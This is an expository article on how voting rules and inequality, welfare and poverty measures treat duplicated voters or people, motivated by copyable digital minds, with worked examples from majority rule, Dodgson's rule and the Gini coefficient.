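# Copied minds, replication invariance and voting weight

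## Copying one voter and copying the whole electorate

Voting theorists and economists who study inequality share a principle that only proportions matter. If every person is replaced by the same number of duplicates, the result stays the same. This is called homogeneity in voting theory and replication invariance in the measurement of inequality and welfare. The principle does not cover a population in which only some people have duplicates. That gap has had little practical importance because nobody can duplicate an adult human, but it would matter a great deal for minds that run as software, because software is easy to copy.

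Wei Dai (2010), in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, presents the problem as a short story set in 2045. A villain named Dr. Evil is losing a race to build the first machine intelligence. Within a week, his rivals will start an AI that gives equal weight to all of humanity. Dr. Evil cannot build a competing AI in time, but he can scan a brain and run it as a program, so he considers uploading himself and making a trillion copies. If uploads count as human, everyone else together would then hold less than 1 percent of the total weight, provided the human population is below about 10.1 billion.

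His obstacle is storage, since he has room for only a few hundred uploads. A trillion identical files would compress to little more than the size of one, but he worries that the AI might treat identical compressed files as a single person. He therefore gives each copy one unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their information, so the archive still fits, and now no two of them are the same. An extra person's worth of influence costs him only the memory that it takes to record one distinguishing experience. (His copies also sit in storage instead of running, which raises the further puzzle of whether a stored file is a person at all.)

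The AI in the story follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under CEV, an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had reflected further. CEV needs a rule for counting people because a wish gains force as more humans share it and loses force as more of them disagree.

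Dai's "equal weighting" somewhat simplifies Yudkowsky's proposal. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but he rejected a plain majority count and also gave weight to the strength and clarity of people's wishes. This would probably not stop Dr. Evil. A trillion copies of one determined man would presumably want much the same thing, and want it strongly, so counting strength might even help him. Readers of the post suggested remedies ranging from setting an earlier census date to abandoning the counting of individuals.

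### Copies, lineages, profiles and weights

A *copy* is a running mind made by duplicating another mind's state. It starts with that mind's memories, values and opinions, and may diverge afterwards. A *lineage* is an original mind together with all copies descended from it. Someone with no copies is a lineage of one, and someone with 21 copies belongs to a lineage of 22.

Voting theorists describe an election by its *profile*, a record of how many voters submit each possible ballot. In a two-candidate election, "sixty for A, forty for B" is a complete profile. It leaves out who the voters are and where they came from, so it doesn't show whether two matching ballots came from strangers or from a woman and her duplicate.

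*Voting weight* is the number by which officials multiply a ballot before adding it to the total. In a public election everybody's weight is normally 1, while company shareholders' votes typically count in proportion to the shares they own. For copies, the useful quantity is W(n), the total voting weight of a lineage with n members, including the original. We set W(1) = 1, so that a person without copies has the ordinary single vote.

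These voters are hypothetical, since nobody has uploaded a human being. *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, from the University of Warwick, summarises a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang. Scientists can map every connection in the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and mapping it in the same detail is far beyond what is now technically or economically feasible. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, is more optimistic that human brain emulation will eventually be achieved, but still describes it as "likely a few decades away".

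Uploading is only one way a copyable mind might arise. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about *digital minds*, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, whether or not they are modelled on a human brain. The median respondent gave a 90 percent probability that such minds are possible in principle, 20 percent that someone will have created one by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Respondents thought the first would most likely be machine-learning systems rather than brain simulations. Assuming this happens by 2040, their median estimate was that digital minds would match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already found digital minds likely or important, so the figures are better evidence that some informed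 people take the possibility seriously than of when digital minds will arrive. Companies already copy AI software routinely, but people dispute whether any of it amounts to a mind.

A voting rule is a function from ballots to outcomes, so a proof about how it treats duplicated ballots holds whether or not anyone ever builds a duplicate voter. The theorist only has to assume that copies could exist, that they could cast ballots, and that some people might have more of them than others.

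### Sixty votes to forty

Take 100 voters choosing between A and B. Sixty prefer A and forty prefer B, so A wins under majority rule.

Now suppose that every voter gains one duplicate, who votes the same way. The count becomes 120 to 80. A's lead has grown from 20 votes to 40, but A's share is still 60 percent and A still wins. Multiplying the electorate by any positive number k gives the same result, because 60k exceeds 40k. *Uniform replication* means replacing every individual in a population with the same number k of duplicates.

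If a single B supporter in the original hundred instead adds 21 copies of herself, all of whom vote for B, and nobody else is copied, B wins by 61 ballots to 60. This is *selective copying*, the duplication of some individuals and not others. It works by changing vote shares, and here it raises B's from 40 percent to just over 50. She needs at least 21 copies to secure the win, because 20 would produce a tie.

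In general, a supporter of the losing side needs one more copy than the winning margin to reverse the result, if every copy votes as the original does. The size of the electorate matters only because it affects that margin. In a country where ten million voters split 50.5 to 49.5 percent, the margin is 100,000 votes, so one voter on the losing side could reverse the result with 100,001 such copies.

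If votes are counted by lineage, the reversal disappears. The B supporter and her 21 copies form one lineage and the other 99 voters form one each, so the result is 60 lineages to 40, as it was before she copied herself.

Counting by lineage requires information that the profile lacks. The vote would also have been 61 to 60 if 21 different B supporters had each made one copy, or if 21 strangers who preferred B had moved into town. Any method that uses only the profile must give the same winner in all these cases. Someone who thinks the newcomers should swing the election but the copies should not needs a record of who descends from whom.

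There are three main ways to set the weight of a lineage. *Per-copy weighting* gives every copy one full vote, so W(n) = n. *Per-lineage weighting* gives a lineage one vote however many copies it has, so W(n) = 1. *Capped weighting* lets a lineage's weight grow with its copies up to a limit, which may be a fixed number of votes or a share of the total. A similar rule lets each further copy add less weight than the one before.

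The table applies these rules to the example, with an arbitrary cap of five votes per lineage. Each entry gives A's total first.

| Rule | Everyone doubled | One B voter adds 21 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Per-copy | 120 to 80, A wins | 60 to 61, B wins |
| Per-lineage | 60 to 40, A wins | 60 to 40, A wins |
| Capped at five votes | 120 to 80, A wins | 60 to 44, A wins |

All the rules elect A when everyone doubles. If nobody has copies at the start, copying everyone the same number of times leaves every lineage the same size, so any rule that gives equal weight to lineages of equal size will preserve each candidate's share of the vote. This case therefore gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

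When only one voter is copied, the weighting rules do give different results, and in this example the winner depends on W(22), the total weight of the copied voter's lineage. The other 39 B supporters contribute 39 votes, so B wins if W(22) is greater than 21. Per-copy weighting sets it at 22. A cap of 21 would produce a tie, and any lower cap would leave A in office.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expected that people who could duplicate themselves at will would not keep a rule of one vote per copy. They imagined constitutional changes to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, they suggested, the creator might have to share her voting power with her copies. If the 22 in the example shared it equally, each would hold 1/22 of a vote.

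### A copy's welfare and a copy's say

Saying that a copy should have one twenty-second of a vote does not imply that it is worth one twenty-second of a person. *Moral weight* is how much a being's welfare counts when others decide how to treat it. *Voting weight* is how much its ballot counts when a group makes a decision. The two can differ greatly even among humans. A six-year-old's pain matters as much as anyone's, though she has no vote.

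Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, treat copies in a similar way, though they call their propositions tentative. On welfare, they count every copy, proposing that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. They also suggest a principle of non-discrimination by origin, under which two beings have the same moral status if they function alike, have the same conscious experience and differ only in how they came into existence. Together, these propositions imply that a headache that afflicts 22 copies is about 22 times as bad as one headache.

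Bostrom and Shulman deny that equal moral status requires equal treatment in every respect. One of their examples is a limit on the political power of copies that result from illegal mass-replication. The limit would reduce the incentive to make such copies and soften the consequences once they exist. The example depends partly on the copying being illegal, so it is less clear what they would say about a copy made legally. But they also say more broadly that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

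Even if nobody has bad intentions, there is a reason to treat the two weights differently. A new copy can suffer, and its suffering adds to whatever the original feels, but its first ballot repeats an opinion already counted. This reason weakens with time, since a copy that has lived its own life for ten years may disagree with its original about many things.

The separation also has a drawback. People vote partly to protect their interests, and in the example, counting by lineage puts A in office although 61 of the 121 minds who must live with the decision wanted B. Minds whose welfare matters fully but whose votes hardly count have to rely on the goodwill of other voters. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that ordinary democratic principles would entitle digital minds to political control if they became an enormous majority. They also urge anyone defending special privileges for humans to consider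 first how similar positions were once widely accepted and used to justify oppressing other human groups. They defend shared voting power on the ground that it would be acceptable among humans who had the same ability to copy themselves, and so need not single out digital minds.

Restricting votes also does not remove every advantage of having copies. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If each digital mind has as strong a claim to the payment as each human, a fast-copying population could soon exhaust the state's budget, or push an equal payment below what a human needs to live on. Under per-lineage weighting, a lineage of a million would still have one vote, but each of its members would have a claim to the payment.

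## Homogeneity in voting theory

When every voter in the electorate of 100 gained a duplicate, A kept 60 percent of the vote and still won. To state the principle in general, voting theorists treat a voting rule as a function f that takes a profile P and returns the set of winners, f(P). The set has one member unless there is a tie. For any positive whole number k, kP is the profile that contains k ballots for every ballot in P. If P is "sixty for A, forty for B", then 2P is "120 for A, eighty for B". A rule is homogeneous if, for every profile P and every k,

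f(kP) = f(P).

The equation has to hold for ties as well. A rule that elects A alone from P, but returns a tie between A and B from 2P, is not homogeneous. Some terrible rules are also homogeneous. For example, electing whoever gets the fewest votes is homogeneous, because duplicating every ballot leaves the last-place candidate in last place.

### From counts to proportions

*Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (Woodall, 1994) sets out homogeneity alongside anonymity, the axiom that the outcome does not depend on which voter cast which ballot. The result depends only on the number of ballots of each type under an anonymous rule, and only on the proportion of each type under a homogeneous one.

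The second statement looks stronger than f(kP) = f(P), since two electorates can have the same proportions without one being a multiple of the other. But it follows in a few steps. Let P have p voters and Q have q voters, with the same proportions of each ballot. Then qP and pQ both contain pq ballots in those proportions, so they have identical counts, and an anonymous rule must treat them alike. Homogeneity gives the rest:

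f(P) = f(qP) = f(pQ) = f(Q).

For example, under a homogeneous voting rule, a committee that splits 3 to 2 and a town meeting that splits 60 to 40 must reach the same result, because multiplying the committee's votes by 20 gives the town meeting's.

A theorist can therefore discard the size of the electorate and describe an election by listing the fraction of voters who cast each possible ballot. With two candidates, the list is a point on a line running from 0 to 100 percent support for one of them. With three candidates and complete rankings, there are six possible ballots, so the list has six entries. Mathematicians call the set of all such lists a simplex. A voting rule divides the simplex into regions, one for each winner, which meet at the ties. Hadjibeyli and Wilson note in *Distance Rationalization of Anonymous and Homogeneous Voting Rules* that this description fits most voting rules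 in use and most of those that theorists study.

Homogeneity also gives a meaning to fractional votes, which any scheme for discounting copies is likely to need. If the B supporter with 21 copies shares one vote equally with them, each of the 22 members of her lineage has 1/22 of a vote. Nobody can cast 1/22 of a ballot, but multiplying every weight by 22 gives whole numbers. The 60 A supporters then count for 1,320 ballots, the other 39 B supporters for 858, and the lineage for 22. A wins by 1,320 to 880, which is still 60 percent to 40. If two of the copies defect to A, the count becomes 1,322 to 878.

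Fractional voting weights can be turned into whole numbers by multiplying them all by a number that clears the fractions. Under a homogeneous rule f, the choice of multiplier doesn't affect the result. If d and e both clear the fractions in a weighted profile P, then f(dP) = f(deP) = f(eP). The rule therefore has exactly one homogeneous extension to fractional weights. Without homogeneity, the winner could depend on an arbitrary choice of multiplier.

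Homogeneity is not enough to handle irrational weights. If a lineage's weight were the square root of its size, a lineage of two would have about 1.414 votes, and multiplying that weight by a positive whole number would never give a whole number of ballots. Fractions can approximate the weight arbitrarily closely, but the approximations help only if tiny changes in the proportions do not keep changing the winner, which requires a form of continuity.

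### Smith, Young and Fishburn

Homogeneity cannot be stated for a rule that applies only to a fixed set of voters, because such a rule has no output for an electorate twice the size. Most earlier work fixed the number of voters in advance, but Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, asked for a procedure that works for any number of voters. He could then impose conditions on how the results for different electorates relate to each other. His main condition was that if each of two bodies of voters collectively prefers A to B, the combined body should too.

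H. P. Young used a similar condition in a 1974 paper on the Borda count, a rule under which a voter ranking three candidates gives them 2, 1 and 0 points. In 1975 he extended the approach to points systems generally. Smith's procedures produced a collective ranking of all the candidates, while Young's only had to select a winner or tied winners. Peter Fishburn's 1977 survey *Condorcet Social Choice Functions* then tested particular rules for homogeneity and found that one well-known rule fails it.

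The merger condition has had several names. Smith called it separability and Young called it consistency, but the usual name is now reinforcement, which Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, traces to works that Young and Hervé Moulin each published in 1988. Write P + Q for the profile that pools the ballots of two separate electorates. A rule satisfies reinforcement if, whenever f(P) and f(Q) have at least one winner in common,

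f(P + Q) = f(P) ∩ f(Q),

where the symbol ∩ picks out the winners that the two sets share. If the north elects A, and the south has a tie between A and B, then the whole country should elect A alone. The condition places no demand on the union when the districts have no winner in common.

Reinforcement implies homogeneity. Merging P with a duplicate of itself gives f(2P) = f(P) ∩ f(P) = f(P), and adding further duplicates one at a time gives f(kP) = f(P) for every positive integer k.

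The reverse does not hold. Woodall gives an example, which he credits to David Hill, using the Alternative Vote. Under this rule, officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first preferences and transfer those ballots to the next candidate listed. The rule is homogeneous, since multiplying every count by k never changes who is last. In the example there are three types of ballot, which put A before B, B before C, and C before B:

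| Ballot | District 1 | District 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| B, then C | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C, then B | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Winner | B | B | C |

In the first district C goes out, and B beats A by 7 to 6. In the second A goes out, and B beats C by 7 to 6, so B wins both. In the combined count B has the fewest first preferences and goes out, and C beats A by 17 to 9. Copying either district any number of times would not reveal this reversal, because replication only merges an electorate with others exactly like it.

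### The scoring rules

Reinforcement nearly determines the form of a voting rule. In a *scoring rule*, each ballot gives a fixed number of points to each candidate, and the highest total wins. Plurality voting, which gives one point to a voter's favourite and none to anyone else, is a scoring rule, and so is the Borda count. All scoring rules satisfy reinforcement, because a candidate with the highest total in each of two districts also has the highest combined total.

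Smith and Young proved a converse. If voters submit rankings and a rule is anonymous, neutral and reinforcing, it must be a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. *Neutrality* means that swapping two candidates' names on every ballot swaps them in the result. Adding a continuity condition rules out the tie-breaking rules and leaves only the simple scoring rules.

Anonymity reduces the profile to a set of counts, so pooling electorates means adding their counts. The central step in Myerson's proof then relies on reinforcement. If every electorate in one collection elected A alone, every electorate in another elected B alone, and the two collections added up to the same pile of ballots, reinforcement would make both A and B the only winner from that pile. This is a contradiction, so no two such collections exist. A standard theorem of geometry then guarantees a flat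 boundary between the profiles that elect A and those that elect B. That boundary corresponds to a weighted sum of ballot counts, in which the weight on each type of ballot measures how far it favours A over B.

At this stage, each pair of candidates could have its own set of numbers. Neutrality lets Myerson derive every set from one points system. With ranked ballots, it also ensures that a second-place ranking is worth the same to every candidate.

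The continuity condition, which Myerson calls the overwhelming-majority axiom, excludes some voting rules that use a second rule to break ties. Suppose an election uses plurality voting and breaks ties by the Borda count. Two voters rank the candidates A, B, C and B, C, A. A and B have one first place each, and B wins the tie-break by 3 points to 2. If each voter is replaced with a million duplicates, B still wins, as homogeneity requires. But if one more voter then puts A first, A wins outright with 1,000,001 first places to B's million. The same happens however many duplicates there are. Under the overwhelming-majority axiom, once the rest of the electorate has been replicated often enough, a fixed group of added voters may break a tie but cannot defeat a sole winner.

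Smith and Young assumed that every ballot is a ranking. This excludes approval voting, in which people may give one point to as many candidates as they like, because two voters with the same ranking may sensibly approve different numbers of candidates. Myerson showed that the result holds for any finite set of permitted ballots.

Scoring rules are unusually convenient for weighted voting. A ballot of weight w contributes w times its normal points, and w can be a fraction or an irrational number, so these rules can handle the square-root scheme. However, they don't always elect the *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Many people think that such a candidate should always win, but with three or more candidates, no rule that satisfies reinforcement can guarantee this.

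Suppose six voters are split equally among the rankings A, B, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. The three candidates are in symmetrical positions, so an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a three-way tie. In a second group, two voters rank the candidates B, A, C and one ranks them A, B, C, so B is the Condorcet winner. Reinforcement therefore requires B to win when the groups merge. But A is the Condorcet winner among all nine voters, beating both B and C by 5 to 4.

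Many rules that always elect Condorcet winners are nevertheless homogeneous, since replication multiplies the votes on both sides of every head-to-head contest by the same number. Reinforcement is therefore much more contentious than homogeneity. Woodall gives up reinforcement because no scoring rule can deliver the proportional representation he regards as essential in elections with several seats. Yet he counts homogeneity among four basic axioms and says he is not interested in rules that fail any of them. His one qualification concerns computer programs that round their totals. Such a program may treat two slightly different numbers as equal, and replicating the ballots enough times could make the difference large enough to register and change the result. He therefore applies the axiom to the underlying rule, without the rounding.

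### A quorum, and Dodgson's rule

Some ordinary voting rules are not homogeneous. Suppose a club passes a motion if it gets more yes votes than no votes and at least 50 people vote yes. A vote of 30 to 20 fails. If every member gains a duplicate who votes the same way, the result is 60 to 40 and the motion passes. Support is 60 percent in both cases, but only the second vote meets the fixed threshold. The quorum also violates reinforcement, because two branches could each reject the motion by failing to reach 50 yes votes but pass it when their votes are combined.

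Dodgson's rule also fails homogeneity, which is more surprising because, unlike the quorum, the rule mentions no threshold. It is named after Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, although scholars doubt that he meant to recommend it. The rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it elects whoever needs the fewest switches to become one, where each switch exchanges two neighbouring names on one voter's ranking.

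Fishburn discovered in 1977 that replication can change the winner under this rule. Brandt, in *Some Remarks on Dodgson’s Voting Rule*, gives a compact example with twelve voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | D, C, A, B |
| 2 | B, C, A, D |
| 2 | C, A, B, D |
| 2 | D, B, C, A |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | A, D, B, C |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |

A strict majority is seven votes. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 8 to 4, so those three form a cycle. D loses to A by 7 to 5 and ties B and C at 6 to 6. There is no Condorcet winner.

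A loses only to C. It has four votes in that contest and needs seven, and eight voters rank A immediately below C, so three switches are enough. D needs two more votes against A and one more against each of B and C, so it needs four switches. B needs three more votes against A and one against D, while C needs three against B and one against D, so each needs at least four switches, and A is the sole winner.

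Now let k voters hold each of the original ballots. The electorate has 12k members, so a majority is 6k + 1. A has 4k votes against C and needs 2k + 1 more. D has 5k against A and needs k + 1 more. But D still ties with B and C for every k, so it needs only one more vote against each. D's total is therefore k + 3. B and C each need at least 2k + 2.

| Voters per original ballot | Switches for A | Switches for D | Switches for B or C | Winner |
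|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | at least 4 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | at least 6 | A and D tie |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | at least 8 | D |

The rule adds the switches needed to overcome deficits to those needed to break ties. The number needed to overcome a deficit grows with the electorate, but breaking an exact tie always takes one switch. In a group of twelve, the two tie-breaking switches make up half of D's total, which is enough to make A win. In a group of twelve million they are negligible, and D wins with 1,000,003 switches to A's 2,000,001.

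One repair is to divide each total by k and compare the limits as k grows. A's limit is 2 and D's is 1, so D wins at every size. Fishburn proposed a homogeneous variant of the rule, but Brandt points out that it keeps several other defects. For instance, a winner can still lose because some voters moved her up their rankings.

The example also shows that, under a rule without homogeneity, the winner can depend on how fractional votes are counted. Suppose each of the twelve voters makes two copies, and each resulting trio shares one vote. If officials first add the thirds within each trio, they have the original profile and elect A. If they multiply everything by three to remove the fractions, they have 36 whole ballots and elect D. Both procedures give every trio the same weight, and Dodgson's rule provides no basis for choosing between them.

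### Should only proportions count?

Smith thought homogeneity an extremely natural requirement, and his reason involved something very close to copying. He wrote that if each voter suddenly split into m voters with the same preferences, "it would be hard to imagine how the ‘collective preference’ would change". After the split, each side of every disagreement has the same share of voters as before, so any majority is still a majority.

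Brandt also quotes an argument about representation from the political scientist Hannu Nurmi. Under a rule that is not homogeneous, a representative body's decision depends on how many seats it has as well as on how well its members reflect the public. Suppose a country of twelve million has opinions in exactly the proportions of Brandt's example and sends twelve perfectly representative delegates to a convention. Under Dodgson's rule, the delegates would choose A and the public would choose D, only because the two groups differ in size.

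Defenders of absolute thresholds can reply that absolute numbers sometimes contain information that proportions lose. A quorum, for example, is supposed to stop a handful of members from committing everyone else, but that purpose often justifies a proportional threshold instead. Italy's constitution makes a referendum to repeal a law valid only if a majority of eligible voters take part. If the profile records people who stay at home as well as people who vote, that rule is homogeneous, because doubling both groups leaves the turnout rate unchanged. The club's quorum of 50 yes votes would serve its purpose better if it were set as a share of the membership.

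Fixed costs provide a better reason for counting heads. Imagine a village where 30 people would each gain £100 from a footbridge and 20 would each lose £100, while an outside fund would have to pay £1,500 to build it. The villagers' net gain is £1,000, which is less than the cost. With twice as many villagers on each side, the net gain is £2,000, which is more than the cost. The right decision changes even though the proportions are the same, because the net gain grows with the population and the cost of the bridge does not. Petition thresholds may have a similar rationale. The UK Parliament considers a petition for debate once it has 100,000 signatures, and the debating time in a day does not grow with the population.

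A fixed cost can be treated as a block of extra ballots that does not grow when the electorate is replicated. For example, requiring a motion to win by more than 15 votes is the same as adding 15 permanent no votes and then using majority rule. A vote of 30 to 20 becomes 30 to 35 and fails, while 60 to 40 becomes 60 to 55 and passes. The underlying majority rule is homogeneous, and the outcome changes because the 15 added votes did not double with the rest. The footbridge is therefore less a counterexample to the axiom than a case in which the decision depends on something besides the voters.

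The number of votes can also affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose people are voting on a question of fact with two equally likely answers, and each voter independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. Each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A result of 30 to 20 gives odds of about 58 to 1, a probability of 98.3 percent. A result of 60 to 40 gives odds of more than 3,300 to 1, or 99.97 percent. The same answer is more probable in both cases, so a group that only wants its best guess can use a homogeneous rule, but a group that needs 99.9 percent confidence before acting should act only on the second result.

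This argument depends on where the extra voters came from. Fifty newcomers who examined the question for themselves and happened to split 30 to 20 would add evidence. If the fifty were instead duplicates who merely repeated their originals' answers, they would add none, and the probability should stay at 98.3 percent. On the evidential view, a confidence threshold should therefore respond to the doubled electorate only in the first case, even though the profile is 60 to 40 in both.

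## Replication invariance in measures of inequality and welfare

Suppose half the people in a village earn £10,000 and half earn £30,000, and a city has the same split. Replication invariance, the economist's counterpart of homogeneity, requires a measure of inequality, poverty or welfare to take the same value in both places. This requirement is much easier to defend for inequality than for poverty or welfare.

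### Dalton's principle of population

The idea goes back to the British economist Hugh Dalton. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920), he objected to unequal incomes because they waste potential welfare. He assumed that everyone gets the same welfare from the same income, and that an extra pound does less good the more a person already has. A fixed sum then produces the most welfare when people share it equally. He defined inequality as the total welfare people would have under equal shares, divided by the total they actually have. The ratio is 1 under perfect equality and higher otherwise.

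Nobody knows exactly how welfare depends on income, so Dalton looked for principles that could test a measure of inequality without that knowledge. Under his principle of transfers, moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as the gap between them does not end up wider than before. Incomes of (2, 2) are therefore less unequal than incomes of (1, 3). But the principle does not apply to a comparison of (1, 3) with (1, 2, 3), because a transfer does not change the number of people. Dalton recognised this limit and proposed three further principles for cases in which total income or the number of people varies.

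One of them, which economists now call the principle of population, covers changes in the number of people. Inequality stays the same if the number of people at every income level grows in the same proportion. If x is a list of incomes and I is a measure of inequality, then for every x and every positive whole number k,

I(x, x, ..., x) = I(x),

where the list x appears k times on the left.

Dalton's own definition satisfies the principle, since replicating everyone k times multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of his ratio by k. In one of his examples, welfare is the logarithm of income. With incomes of 1 and 3, total welfare is 1.10, and equal shares would raise it to 1.39, so the ratio is 1.26. With two people at each income, the totals are 2.20 and 2.77, and the ratio is still 1.26.

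Multiplying everyone's income by the same factor, however, changes the ratio. Incomes of 10 and 30 give only 1.05 under the same formula, and Dalton concluded that proportionate additions to all incomes reduce inequality. Many later economists instead adopted *scale invariance*, under which such additions leave inequality unchanged.

The principle of population makes it possible to compare groups of different sizes. To compare (1, 3) with (1, 2, 3), we replicate the first group three times and the second group twice, which gives (1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). Moving one unit from a person with 3 to a person with 1 turns the first list into the second, so the group of three is less unequal. We can bring any two groups to the same size this way, although the principle of transfers will not always be able to rank them.

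The Lorenz curve relies on the same principle. It plots only the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10 percent, the poorest 20 percent and so on, so a population and its replicas have the same curve.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is one of the most widely used measures of inequality. For n people with average income μ, it is

G = (1 / 2n²μ) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The double sum adds the income gap within every ordered pair of people, including each person paired with herself. Dividing by n² gives the average gap, and dividing by 2μ expresses that average as a fraction of twice the mean income. G is zero when everyone has the same income.

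With incomes of 1 and 3, the four ordered pairs have gaps of 0, 2, 2 and 0. The average gap is 1 and 2μ is 4, so G is 0.25. If each person gains a duplicate with the same income, there are 16 ordered pairs, and eight have a gap of 2. The average gap is still 1, so G is still 0.25. In general, k-fold replication multiplies both the sum of the gaps and n² by k², so the average gap does not change.

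| Who gains a duplicate | Incomes | Average gap | Average income | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Both people | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Richer person only | 1, 3, 3 | 0.89 | 2.33 | 0.19 |
| Poorer person only | 1, 1, 3 | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.27 |

Replication invariance guarantees only that the first two rows match. It does not determine whether copying one person should raise or lower inequality, and the Gini can move either way. Duplicating the poorer person once raises the Gini from 0.25 to 0.27, but a second duplicate brings it back to 0.25, and further duplicates push it towards zero. With 99 people on an income of 1 and one person on 3, the Gini is about 0.02. A population made up almost entirely of one person's copies, all with the same income, is nearly equal by this measure.

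These figures assume that each duplicate receives a new income equal to the original's. A copy might instead have to share the original's income. If both people split their incomes with one copy each, the incomes are (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5) and the Gini is again 0.25, but this result depends on scale invariance as well as replication invariance. The Gini falls to 0.08 if only the richer person copies and shares, and rises to 0.42 if only the poorer person does.

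Some economists divide by n(n−1) instead of n², which leaves out the pairs that match a person with herself. They do this because the ordinary Gini is below 1 even when one person has all the income. In that case it is 0.5 in a group of two and 0.75 in a group of four, while the alternative formula gives 1 for both groups.

However, the alternative formula is not replication invariant. For incomes of 1 and 3 it gives 0.5, because the only two people differ by 2. If each person is duplicated, there are six pairs, and two of them consist of a person and her duplicate, who have the same income, so the measure falls to 0.33. The two formulas differ by a factor of n/(n−1), which is 2 in a group of two and very close to 1 in a country of millions.

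Another formula might seem able to combine a fixed maximum with replication invariance. Subramanian (2012), in *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality*, reviews the difficulties of comparing populations of different sizes, and Subramanian proves that this combination is impossible for any measure that also satisfies scale invariance and the principle of transfers. In numbers, the proof runs as follows:

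- By replication invariance, (0, 0, 1, 1) is exactly as unequal as (0, 1).
- By the principle of transfers, (0, 0, 0, 2) is more unequal than (0, 0, 1, 1).
- By scale invariance, (0, 0, 0, 1) is exactly as unequal as (0, 0, 0, 2).

So (0, 0, 0, 1) must be more unequal than (0, 1). But one person in each group has everything, so a measure with the same maximum for every group size would have to give both the same value. Giving up that fixed maximum seems a small loss, since it is worse when one person in four has everything than when one person in two does.

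Adjustments for small populations can break replication invariance, which is easy to overlook. Subramanian (2025), in *Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality*, lists replication invariance among the common axioms and proposes an index that combines the Gini with the gap between average income and the richest person's income. He states that his index satisfies the axiom, but only the version for large populations does. The exact version includes a factor of n²/(n²−1), which shrinks as n grows. For incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 the index is 0.583, and duplicating every income lowers it to 0.566.

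### Total and average welfare

Inequality depends on how people compare with each other, so it is natural that only proportions should count. With welfare, the number of people may matter in its own right. Two of the simplest measures of a population's welfare are the total and the average. Replicating the population multiplies the total but leaves the average unchanged.

Both satisfy a weaker axiom, which applies to rankings instead of values. If x and y have the same number of people and x ranks at least as high as y, then k replicas of x must rank at least as high as k replicas of y. Subramanian (2016) calls this axiom Population Consistency in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule* and states it for inequality and poverty, but it carries over directly to welfare.

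The table compares two groups of two people, before and after doubling. The last column applies a *critical-level* rule, which adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below a threshold, here 7.

| Welfare levels | Total | Average | Total relative to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 10 | 5 | −4 |
| 2, 7 | 9 | 4.5 | −5 |
| 4, 4, 6, 6 | 20 | 5 | −8 |
| 2, 2, 7, 7 | 18 | 4.5 | −10 |

All three rules rank (4, 6) above (2, 7) and keep that order after doubling. But doubling (4, 6) by replication is an improvement under the total, which rises from 10 to 20, neutral under the average, which stays at 5, and a change for the worse under the critical-level sum, which falls from −4 to −8.

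Population Consistency places almost no constraint on the value of additional people. If we multiply average welfare by any positive function of the population's size n, the ranking of equal-sized populations stays the same, because both averages are multiplied by the same number. Multiplying by n gives total welfare. Multiplying by √n gives a rule under which quadrupling a happy population makes it twice as good.

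The stronger axiom, which fixes the value as well as the ranking, is compatible with average welfare but not with total welfare. Anyone who carries it over from inequality to welfare therefore takes a side in population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how many people there should be. Subramanian reproduces an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years in one hell, while ten million suffer equally badly for fifty years minus a day in another. Average welfare is slightly higher in the second hell, so averaging ranks it as better even though it contains a million times as many victims. Adding up welfare avoids this result, but it implies that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

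Total and average welfare conflict more directly when only some people are copied. In a population with welfare levels (4, 6), copying the person at 6 raises both the total and the average. Copying the person at 4 instead raises the total from 10 to 14 but lowers the average from 5 to about 4.7. These figures assume that each copy has welfare of its own, which would be false if identical copies did not have separate experiences.

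### An impossibility result about poverty

A measure of poverty starts with a poverty line, an income below which a person counts as poor. The *headcount ratio*, the share of people below the line, is replication invariant. The *aggregate headcount*, the number of people below the line, doubles when every person is duplicated. Most standard poverty measures are replication invariant, like the headcount ratio.

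Hassoun and Subramanian (2012) proved that replication invariance conflicts with two other plausible axioms, *monotonicity* and *population focus*. Monotonicity holds that poverty falls when a poor person's income rises and nothing else changes. Population focus holds that poverty stays the same when someone who is not poor joins the population.

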